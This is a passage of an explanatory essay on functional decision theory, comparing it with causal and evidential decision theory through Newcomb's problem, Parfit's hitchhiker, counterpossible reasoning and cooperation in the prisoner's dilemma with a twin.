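# Functional decision theory as a standard for choice, its treatment of other agents, and its fit with human behaviour

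## Three jobs for a theory of choice, and the theories that compete

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein have set out in papers from 2017 on. It belongs to decision theory, in which philosophers, economists, statisticians and psychologists study how agents choose, or ought to choose, under uncertainty. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs and everywhere someone accurately predicts it. This usually makes no difference to her choice when nobody predicts her or reasons as she does. If somebody does, FDT can recommend a different choice from causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two older theories that philosophers mostly debate.

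People who argue about FDT do not always mean the same thing when they call it right or wrong. A theory's verdict of "take one box" could be a claim about what an ideal reasoner would do, advice for an ordinary person with little time to think, or a prediction of what most people will do when offered the boxes.

### An ideal, some advice, or a prediction

The *Decision Theory FAQ* that crazy88 co-wrote for the online forum LessWrong (last updated in 2013) divides the field into three parts. A normative standard describes what an ideally rational agent would choose, with unlimited computing power and no lapses of attention. A descriptive model describes how people actually choose, and is judged by how well it predicts their choices. Practical advice is guidance that people with limited time and knowledge can follow to make better choices.

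Home insurance shows how much the three jobs can differ. In *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) imagine a homeowner who faces a 1% chance of a hurricane and has to decide whether to buy cover. Normatively, she should insure if paying the premium would be less than about 1% as bad for her as losing the house without compensation. Few people make this comparison, and those who tried would probably use the wrong numbers, because Gilboa and colleagues report that we judge rare but vivid events to be far likelier than they are. A good descriptive model might therefore predict that she will overpay for cover in the month after a hurricane has been on the news. Practical advice might be to look up how often hurricanes reach her town and ask herself how she would cope without the house before looking at the premium.

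A theory can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Gilboa and colleagues think nearly all executives would accept the basic axioms behind the normative theory, such as the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Yet managers fail to follow the theory even after someone has explained it to them, and many find it useless. This counts against the theory as a description, and perhaps as advice in its textbook form, but it does not show that the ideal is wrong. Good advice also need not resemble the ideal. The FAQ gives the example of the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people stick with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Psychologists have found that some basic training in microeconomics makes the error less likely, though such training is no part of the normative theory. So the complaint that a theory is too complicated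 for human beings could be a decisive objection to a piece of advice, and might count against a descriptive model, but it does not count against an ideal.

The word "prescriptive" has two senses, which blurs these distinctions. In the wide sense, any theory of what one should do is prescriptive, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses "prescribe" this way throughout for FDT, CDT and EDT. Decision researchers often reserve the word for practical advice. Someone can consistently hold that FDT is prescriptive in the wide sense but has little to offer as practical advice.

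### Expected utility, and where the preferences come from

FDT, CDT and EDT share a good deal. On all three, a rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o if a) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is how much she values *o*.

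The agent's values are her own, and they need not be proportional to money. The FAQ compares a sure $1 million with a 50% chance of $3 million. The gamble pays more on average, $1.5 million, but to someone with nothing, the first million may matter far more than the next two. If she assigns utilities of 0 to $0, 1,000 to $1 million and 1,500 to $3 million, the sure thing has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble 750, so it is rational for her to take the sure thing.

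The homeowner's 1% rule follows from the same formula. Suppose she rates an intact house with no premium to pay at 100, a destroyed house with compensation at 90, and a destroyed house without compensation at 0. If the premium lowers the value of the intact house by half a point, she should insure, because insuring is worth 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 99.5, or about 99.4, and not insuring is worth 0.99 × 100, or 99. If the premium lowers it by a full point, insuring is worth only about 98.9, and she should not insure. The break-even premium is a little over 0.9 points, which is 0.01/0.99 of the 90 points that compensation would save her.

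The formula doesn't determine how much she should care about her house. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) assumes that the agent already has degrees of belief and a utility function. A miser and a philanthropist can both maximise expected utility without any error of reasoning and still do very different things with their money.

The three theories disagree about the meaning of "if" in P(o if a). Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, who says that the theories agree about what is valuable and differ only over the standpoint from which an agent should assess her acts. They give the example of a woman who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you might well conclude that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. But if you instead suppose that she had taken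 the $1 in her actual circumstances, you conclude that she would have been $99 poorer.

EDT recommends the act that would be the best news about how things turn out if the agent learned they had chosen it. CDT recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. On the causal view, as Joyce (2009) puts it in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, agents should promote good outcomes even when their acts are a sign of bad outcomes that those acts do not cause. FDT's recommendation depends on what would follow if the agent's decision function returned a different output.

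### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

What an act is evidence of usually matches what it causes, and in those cases all three theories recommend the same choice. Philosophers distinguish the theories with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Beforehand, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has now left, and the contents of box B are already fixed.

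An EDT agent takes only box B. Given that she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 (Yudkowsky and Soares treat dollars as utility for simplicity). Given that she takes both, the chance is 1%, so two-boxing is worth $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Her choice cannot change what is already in box B, so the probability *p* that it is full is the same whichever way she chooses, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates this reasoning by supposing that box B has no back and that a friend can see inside. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, taking both boxes yields another $1,000. Causal decision theorists know that two-boxers nearly always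 go home with $1,000 while one-boxers get rich. They usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, as an eccentric would by offering a fortune to anyone who believes the sky is green.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with a second player in place of the predictor. Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that when the players are psychological twins, this is a Newcomb problem, and the payoffs to each player are the same as in that problem, which supports his claim.

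| | Box B is full, or the other player cooperates | Box B is empty, or the other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only box B, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In either column, the top row pays $1,000 more. This is the entire causal argument for defecting, and it applies against any opponent whose choice the agent cannot influence. An EDT agent's choice depends on who the other player is. If he is a stranger and her choice gives her no evidence about his, she also defects. If the other player is her twin, who reasons exactly as she does, she cooperates, because if she cooperates, the twin almost certainly has too. FDT also has her cooperate with the twin and take one box from the predictor, but for different reasons than EDT.

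Judged by winnings, EDT looks like the better theory in these cases. The standard case against it is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains anyway, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining cannot remove it.

The smoking example is a weaker objection to EDT than its fame suggests. It works only if the agent is unsure of her own desires. According to the "tickle defence", an agent who notices that she craves a cigarette already has the bad news and learns nothing more by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and keep it for its place in the history. Soares and Levinstein replace it with a case about a blackmail letter, in which an agent who knows her own mind perfectly well would still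 pay under EDT, because paying would be good news.

The agent who does best across Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem takes one box and smokes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both, since in each problem something beyond her control has settled the million and she is only deciding whether to take a sure thousand. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment. Suppose a CDT agent is offered the chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her. She will accept, because binding herself causes the predictor to fill the box. If she is offered the chance to bind herself never to smoke, she will refuse, because doing so cannot remove a lesion. So even by the causal theorist's own standards, there is some difference between the two problems. This does not prove that one-boxing is rational once the predictor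 has gone, since a causal theorist can accept the binding offer and still insist on taking both boxes when there is no such offer.

### How FDT came about

The attempt to build a theory around that difference began on LessWrong. In August 2009 Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* described a decision algorithm for an artificial agent. The algorithm takes preferences as given and works out how returning one output instead of another would affect every program that runs it or something logically equivalent to it. The post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as the *Timeline of decision theory* notes. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a later form of the idea, in which the best agent has the best policy, meaning a complete plan that assigns a choice to everything she might observe, and judges policies by the beliefs she had before observing any of it.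 Yudkowsky had been working on a closely related theory, timeless decision theory, which he summarised in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* within days of Dai's post and set out in a long paper in 2010. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) argued that neither CDT nor EDT could describe an idealised procedure for artificial systems to approximate. Soares and Levinstein presented FDT under its present name at a workshop in May 2017, calling it a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and Yudkowsky and Soares argued for it at the length of a book chapter the same year. A version of the workshop paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), was published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

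### The job its authors give it

Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly clear about which of the three jobs FDT is meant to do. They introduce it as a "normative principle for action" and close by suggesting that it may be "the correct normative theory of rational choice". Soares and Levinstein describe its rivals, CDT and EDT, as theories of "ideal rational action". Critics also treat FDT as a normative theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) reads the 2017 paper as claiming that certain choices decision theorists have called irrational are in fact rational, because people who make them fare better. He disagrees with that claim, but he too is arguing about which choices are rational.

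Some passages go further. Yudkowsky and Soares credit FDT with "practical feasibility", and they apply it to a person who hates the gym but wants to be fit, and who should see that her decision this week is the same one she will face next week. They also promise a step-by-step procedure for anyone who already has a probabilistic model of the world and an account of what depends on their decision function. This is at least a step towards practical advice, though it requires a lot of the user. As for prediction, Yudkowsky mentioned in his 2009 summary that he had run some informal experiments in an online chat, and that most people's choices fitted his theory better than CDT or EDT. He called the experiments ad hoc, and whether FDT models people is still disputed.

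The normative reading also fits how Yudkowsky and Soares handle complexity. They concede that a realistic agent could not solve their equations, because her model of the world would need a variable for every one of her beliefs and she could not search through every possible action. CDT and EDT have the same problem, so it is no reason to prefer any of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares study the ideal case because they expect limited agents who approximate the three theories to show similar strengths and weaknesses relative to one another. They reason that an agent approximating EDT will behave differently from one approximating CDT, even if both are imperfect. That seems right, but a difference in behaviour doesn't guarantee that the approximations will rank in the same order as the ideal theories. A rough attempt at FDT could in principle do worse than a rough attempt at CDT if people make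 large enough errors about who is predicting them.

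## How functional decision theory reaches a choice

FDT, CDT and EDT differ over what an agent should change when she imagines taking each of her options. An FDT agent changes the output of her decision function, the rule that takes her situation as input and returns her choice, and then changes everything else that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to choose and then throws away. She need not believe that any of the scenarios is true.

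In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent reasons like this:

1. She models her situation. The model contains the two boxes, the payoffs, and a predictor who studied how she makes decisions and is right 99% of the time.
2. She marks every place in the model where something runs her decision function or predicts its output. Here there are two: her own brain and the predictor's picture of her.
3. She supposes that the function returns "one box", and changes both places to match, so that box B is 99% likely to be full. Then she supposes that it returns "two boxes", which makes box B 99% likely to be empty.
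4. She computes the expected utility of each output, and gets the same $990,000 and $11,000 as an EDT agent.
5. She returns the better output, and takes one box.

A CDT agent would object only to marking the predictor's picture in step 2 and changing it in step 3, because she cannot now affect what the predictor thought yesterday.

### What depends on a decision function

In step 2, the agent looks for a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems have this relation when their behaviour depends on the same function, whether or not either causally affects the other. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If you see 7336 on one, you can be fairly sure that the other will show it too, though no signal passes between them.

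Calculators on Earth have some shared history, but they would agree even without it. A working calculator built on the far side of the universe, by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, would also show 7336 because of a fact about addition. In the abstract of their journal article, Soares and Levinstein say that implementations of one function have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

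Causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down what it shows. What she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because if it showed something different, she would write something different. Correlation alone does not imply subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. So when an FDT agent considers what would follow if the Paris calculator were a different colour, it should assume that the Tokyo calculator stays pink.

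Newcomb's predictor resembles the second calculator, and the lesion in the smoking problem resembles the coincidence of colour. The predictor has a model of the agent, which might be a mental picture, some notes or a computer simulation, and bases the prediction on what the model does. An imperfect model weakens this dependence but does not remove it. The lesion involves no such model. It gives the agent a taste for smoking, and so determines which of two decision functions she has, one with the taste and one without. She doesn't know which she has, but supposing that the function with the taste returns "smoke" does not change her probability *r* of having the lesion. Smoking then comes out better by *r* × $1,000, the chance that this function controls her act times the value of smoking, so she smokes.

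### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares's equation 4 expresses the procedure in one line:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do(F = a) )

The symbols mean the following:

- P is the agent's probability distribution, her degrees of belief about everything in her model.
- G is a graph whose arrows show which things in the model depend on which.
- x is what she has observed.
- a is one of the choices open to her, and argmaxₐ picks the choice that makes the expression after it largest.
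- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value.
- F is a variable in her model that stands for the output of FDT on these same inputs, P, G and x. (Yudkowsky and Soares write it as FDT with the three inputs underlined.)
- do(F = a) is an instruction to set F to a, follow the arrows of G outwards, recompute whatever they lead to, and leave the rest as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl invented this operation to represent causal interventions.

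This involves some self-reference, because F names the result of the calculation the agent is still doing. The self-reference is harmless, because she can name the result without knowing what it is, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

The three theories look like this side by side:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | ACT = a, OBS = x )

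CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E( V | do(F = a) )

ACT is the agent's physical act and OBS is what she observes. When an EDT agent evaluates an act, she keeps every correlation between it and the rest of the world. A CDT agent hypothetically sets ACT directly, which cuts it off from its causes, including the disposition that the predictor examined. An FDT agent hypothetically sets the output of her decision function, and both the act and the prediction depend on that output.

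Yudkowsky and Soares describe two differences between FDT and CDT. An FDT agent sets the variable F instead of ACT, and she also treats observations differently. A CDT agent who observes x rules out all possibilities in which she would have observed something else, while an FDT agent uses x to decide which output to set. If she sees that a box is full, she asks what her function should return on the input "full", and she may still consider scenarios in which she never sees a full box. In the ordinary Newcomb problem there is nothing relevant to observe, so only the first difference matters.

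Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a more general operation for determining how the world would look if any given logical sentence were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has an accurate graph. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl has worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares call "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

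### Newcomb's problem at any level of accuracy

Now let the predictor's accuracy be *p* instead of 99%, so that whichever output the function returns, the prediction matches it with probability *p*. Then:

EU(one box) = p × 1,000,000

EU(two boxes) = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Taking one box is better if 1,000,000p > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, which simplifies to p > 0.5005, the same threshold as for EDT. The predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

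An FDT agent cannot always take *p* directly from the predictor's track record, as an EDT agent can. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who relies on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. The predictor might be right 60% of the time without knowing anything about how a particular person decides. If a Scottish FDT agent supposes that her function returns "two boxes", she is still Scottish, and the box is as likely to be full as before. On the most natural reading of the theory, she should take both boxes.

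For any predictor, let *f*₁ be the probability that box B is full if the function returns "one box", and *f*₂ the probability that it is full if the function returns "two boxes". Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*f*₁ and taking two is worth 1,000,000*f*₂ + 1,000, so the agent should take one box if *f*₁ − *f*₂ is greater than 0.001. For the predictor with accuracy *p*, the difference is 2*p* − 1, which gives the threshold of 0.5005 again. For the predictor who goes by nationality, the difference is zero, and it would still be zero if every Scot had always taken one box.

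An FDT agent who knows that she is going to take one box is 99% sure that the box is full, but she still doesn't take the other $1,000 as well. She compares taking one box with a scenario in which she takes both, and in that scenario her function returns "two boxes" and the predictor has probably left box B empty. She thinks it makes no sense to vary her choice while holding an accurate prediction of it constant, but she doesn't believe that a signal travels back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare holding the prediction constant to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. A causal theorist will reply that the contents of a closed box are the sort of thing one should hold constant.

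### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the role of observations. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. The hitchhiker values her survival at $1,000,000. Should she pay when she gets to the city?

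Once rescued, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay. The CDT agent refuses because paying would now cause only the loss of $1,000, and the EDT agent because she already knows she is safe, so learning that she had paid would be bad news. If such agents understand themselves, they know in the desert that they won't pay, so they can't sincerely promise to. The driver nearly always notices this and leaves them to die.

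An FDT agent in the city asks what her function should return on the input "I am in the city", which is the output the driver was predicting. Suppose the driver is also 99% accurate at recognising sincere promises, and count death in the desert as zero. If the function returns "pay", the hitchhiker has a 99% chance of surviving and paying $1,000, which is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010. If it returns "refuse", she has a 1% chance of surviving and keeping her money, which is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. So she pays, even though she knows she is already safe.

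The hitchhiker still uses what she has observed, since she would be setting a different output if she had observed something else. But she also weighs the branch in which she dies in the desert, even though she knows it isn't real. Ranking options by her earlier beliefs in this way makes the theory updateless. An updateless agent acts as she would have bound herself to act if given the chance in advance. This is attractive in the hitchhiker's case, but it also leads to FDT's most criticised verdict, that an agent in a case of MacAskill's should take a box she knows contains a bomb.

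Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure as the driver's case. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 for the same reason it recommends paying the driver. Many people want to pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a framing effect, since one story makes death in the desert vivid and the other makes the money vivid, though they note that refusing to pay would betray someone who saved your life. If that moral difference explains the intuition, people may be right to treat the cases differently, because they care about more than money and survival.

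### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

The hitchhiker could also choose a whole policy, such as "pay if I reach the city, and crawl towards the road if I don't". Equation 4 instead sets the function's output only for the observation the agent has made, and uses her beliefs about what the function would return for the others. Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. They leave it out to keep the exposition simple because, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in some problems with several agents. The 2017 paper is therefore committed to paying the driver and to counting scenarios that the agent's observations have ruled out, but under its formula she still chooses one act at a time.

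An experimenter puts one copy of an agent in a red room and another in a blue room, and pays them both $100 if one presses the "left" button and the other presses "right". The copy in the red room chooses the function's output for "red", and her better choice depends on what the function returns for "blue". If she thinks both outputs for "blue" are equally likely, her options tie, and she breaks the tie by some rule, such as alphabetical order. The copy in the blue room reasons the same way and uses the same rule, so they press the same button and get nothing. Agents who choose whole policies would both settle on "left in red, right in blue", or both on the reverse, and get paid.

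### Two attempts to make the theory precise

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, pull apart the two ways in which FDT departs from CDT. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each, which determines how the event responds to whatever feeds into it. For an agent's decision, this second node is her decision rule, for instance "take one box if I see that it is full". In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. A CDT agent sets the decision, and nothing flows back up to the rule. In their version of FDT, the agent sets the rule, and the change flows both to her decision and to the prediction:

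E( U | do(rule = d) )

Here U is utility and d is a candidate rule. MacDermott and colleagues let the agent choose the whole rule, which is closer to the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer than to equation 4. The formula also leaves out the agent's observations. Updateless behaviour requires both changes. An agent who compares rules for responding to a full box, but takes it as given that the box is full, will still find that the rule "take both" pays $1,000 more.

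An agent can be updateless without being a functional decision theorist. MacDermott and colleagues define six theories by combining three ways of working out what goes along with a choice (evidence, physical causation and logical dependence) with two ways of treating observations. The theories choose as follows:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
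| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT that updates on observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

FDT leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box because it is updateless, and an updateless causal theorist would do the same. She would still defect against her twin, because her rule does not physically cause the twin's. To cooperate for FDT's reason, an agent has to treat the twin's rule as a logical consequence of her own.

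Mechanised graphs also remove a paradox from problems with transparent boxes. An agent might take one box only if she sees that the million is missing. A predictor who had to forecast this agent's actual choice would always be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by having the predictor forecast how the agent's rule would respond to a particular observation, such as a full box. The driver in the desert likewise predicts what the hitchhiker would do in the city, even though the hitchhiker may never get there.

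This precision doesn't help anyone find out what depends on what. MacDermott and colleagues compare how one could estimate the probabilities each theory uses. For EDT, you could watch similar agents face the same problem. For CDT, you could run a trial that randomly assigned acts to similar agents, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. For FDT, you would need to know what would happen if every instance of a decision rule behaved differently, and nobody can yet say how to find that out, even in principle. They suggest updateless EDT as a probably adequate substitute, since it agrees with FDT in all three problems in the table and needs only ordinary statistics. It does seem to disagree with FDT about the smoking lesion, but philosophers doubt that this problem is well defined.

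Another way to make FDT precise is to do without graphs and treat it as a search through programs. The environment is then a program that takes a policy as its input and returns a utility, and the agent picks the policy with the highest score:

best policy = argmax over policies of Environment(policy)

For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the environment program runs the policy once to get the prediction, fills the boxes, runs the policy again to get the choice, and pays out. "One box" scores $1,000,000 and "two boxes" scores $1,000. Subjunctive dependence here only means that the program runs the same policy in two places. CDT corresponds to adding a line just before the payout that replaces the policy's choice with a different one. If an agent could do that without the predictor foreseeing it, she could collect $1,001,000. On this view, FDT and CDT disagree about what an agent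 is able to change. A causal theorist could accept the program and still object that the first run is over by the time the agent is deciding, and that she only wants to know what to do in the second.

Every policy on the list is a possible program, so the search doesn't seem to require the agent to imagine anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar shortcut, in which the agent asks which other decision function she would do best to imitate, and concluded that it doesn't remove the difficulty. A real predictor predicts the function that the agent actually has. To evaluate another function, she must imagine that the predictor would respond as if her actual function behaved like the other one, which is what needed explaining. This problem doesn't arise in the search program because its author has already decided to run the same policy for both the agent's choice and the prediction.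 If the predictor went by nationality, the author would have to decide whether the prediction should run the policy at all, and the formula doesn't help with that.

### Supposing the impossible

If a decision function returns "one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity. Supposing that it returns "two boxes" is therefore like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. A conditional with an impossible "if" part is called a counterpossible, and philosophers have not settled on an account of which ones are true.

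*Contaminated Worlds Theory* gives five readings of "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336". On one of them, addition works normally except for this pair of numbers. On another, the numeral 1048 refers to some other number. If we take the formula literally and subtract 1048 from both sides, we find that 6288 is not equal to itself. A decision function raises a similar question. If it returned "two boxes", would it be making an exception in this one case, or following a different method everywhere? Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the answer matters because FDT might recommend an act in one problem for the advantages of a different act in another. This could happen if an agent cannot suppose a different output in one problem while holding the outputs in other problems constant.

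Schwarz also has a more basic worry, which is that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians who suppose one in order to refute it accept whatever follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent could try to avoid this by keeping basic arithmetic fixed while supposing the false output. But basic arithmetic rules that output out, so her probabilities would no longer obey the standard laws. MacAskill adds that when he imagines the nearest world where a truth of arithmetic fails, he imagines one with different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms. To apply FDT, he would have to imagine the same room with an empty box in it.

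Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty with counterpossibles as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a few counterpossibles, mostly about how a predictor would respond to a different output. People seem to manage this already, since they can often tell when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices affect what others expect.

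The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because they don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may know that her function returns "one box" and still have to consider what would follow if it didn't. The best technical reply has the same limitation. It comes from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that no one has yet proved or refuted, without being certain of everything that follows from what one knows. This is a good answer to the charge that no sensible probabilities could leave a mathematical fact open. But it gives the probability that box B is full, treating the function's returning "one box" as evidence, so an agent who relied on it would be closer to EDT. A defender who offers this reply has to concede that the counterpossibles FDT needs are still undefined.

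A defender could also argue that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act, so a CDT agent also considers things that cannot happen. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about the idea of control, and it has some force. Still, a different act would conflict with the past or the laws of nature, whereas a different output of the same function on the same input would conflict with logic. We can describe, without contradiction, a physical system that is suddenly in a different state.

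Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't choose an easier supposition, namely "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem". This is an ordinary contingent claim, since such agents are possible. The supposition would work for a predictor who had studied the agent, because the predictor would have found a different kind of person. It may not work for a twin in another room, who could stay the same while the agent became a different kind of person. To rule that out, the agent would have to hold their resemblance fixed, and would need a reason to do so that didn't already assume subjunctive dependence.

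### When two systems run the same function

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an agent would need to know which systems run her decision function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign in front of an answer when ours doesn't, and omits it when ours does. The foreign calculator computes a different function if the sign means what it means to us, but the same function in a different notation if foreigners use the sign for positive numbers. The physical process is the same either way, so what it computes depends on how we interpret it.

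One could answer that the two calculators are the same up to translation, and that FDT requires no more than this. That resolves the example, but we still have to decide which translations to allow. MacAskill argues that if we allow enough of them, some part of the US economy might happen to match an agent's decision function, and she would have to consider how the economy would change if she took two boxes. If we allow only exact copies, FDT doesn't cover a predictor whose model of the agent is rough but reliable.

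Many good predictors have no such model. MacAskill's examples include one who knows how the agent has acted in the past, and one who paints the transparent box green because the agent will struggle to leave behind a box in her favourite colour. Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill replies that this would remove much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That is true for people who take one box because those who do so end up rich, but someone who takes one box because the prediction depends on how she decides has reason to care how the predictor works.

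MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a predictor from a mere physical process. We could start with a lesion and gradually make it more complicated until it became an agent who makes predictions. At some point FDT would switch from two boxes to one, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference to what is rational. However, any theory that maximises expected utility switches abruptly when one option overtakes another, so this is not a special fault of FDT. If dependence comes in degrees, *f*₁ − *f*₂ could rise smoothly from zero, and the recommendation would change as it passed 0.001. At that point the two options are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

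This answer assumes that *f*₁ − *f*₂ has a value in the intermediate cases. It clearly has one for an exact copy of a computer program, but FDT does not yet provide a way to work it out for an old friend who guesses what you will do partly by thinking as you would and partly by remembering what you did last time.

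## When the theory recommends cooperation, and when it does not

The prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin is the easiest place to see why an FDT agent would cooperate, because the twin shares all of your reasoning. An old friend is a hard case for FDT because he shares only some of it.

### Cooperating with a twin

The twins choose in separate rooms, for the same prizes as before, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an FDT agent thinks roughly as follows:

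1. My twin is going through the same reasoning as I am, including this step.
2. Whatever conclusion this reasoning reaches, it reaches in both rooms.
3. If it concludes "cooperate", we both cooperate and I get $1,000,000.
4. If it concludes "defect", we both defect and I get $1,000.
5. I would rather have the million, so I conclude "cooperate".

A CDT agent disagrees at step 2, because she keeps her twin's act fixed when she imagines changing her own. She therefore also considers the two outcomes in which only one twin cooperates. The FDT agent excludes them because they would require one function to return two different outputs on the same input.

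None of the steps depends on the twin's welfare. An FDT agent cooperates even if she cares only about her own winnings. A paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that values only the number of paperclips, also cooperates if the prizes are paperclips.

Step 2 requires the twins to think alike and to be in the same situation. Soares and Levinstein specify that the twin has the same options and knowledge as the agent, and ranks the outcomes the same way. If the twin knew something the agent didn't, he would be running the function on a different input, and her output would no longer determine his.

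The idea that similar reasoners should cooperate is older than FDT. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace a version of it, known as superrationality, to Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about it in 1983. *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, on the blog Technically Exists, explains how superrationality differs from FDT. A superrational agent expects other superrational agents in her position to decide as she does, but otherwise reasons like a CDT agent. She cooperates with her twin but takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor is superrational too, because the predictor faces a different decision. FDT treats the two problems alike because the predictor's model of the agent plays the same role as the twin.

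### From an exact copy to a stranger

With these prizes, defecting adds only $1,000 to a possible million, so even a very weak link between the players justifies cooperating. Defecting is more tempting in an illustrative game with smaller payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

Suppose there is a probability *q* that the other player's choice comes from the agent's own function, running on the same input. If it doesn't, he cooperates with probability *b* whatever she does. Then:

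EU(cooperate) = 3 × [q + (1 − q)b]

EU(defect) = 1 + 4(1 − q)b

Cooperating is better if 3q > 1 + (1 − q)b. If half of unrelated players cooperate, *q* must be above 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold falls to one third if none of them cooperate and rises to one half if all of them do. The more often she expects unrelated players to cooperate, the surer she must be that this one reasons as she does, because she gains more by defecting if he doesn't.

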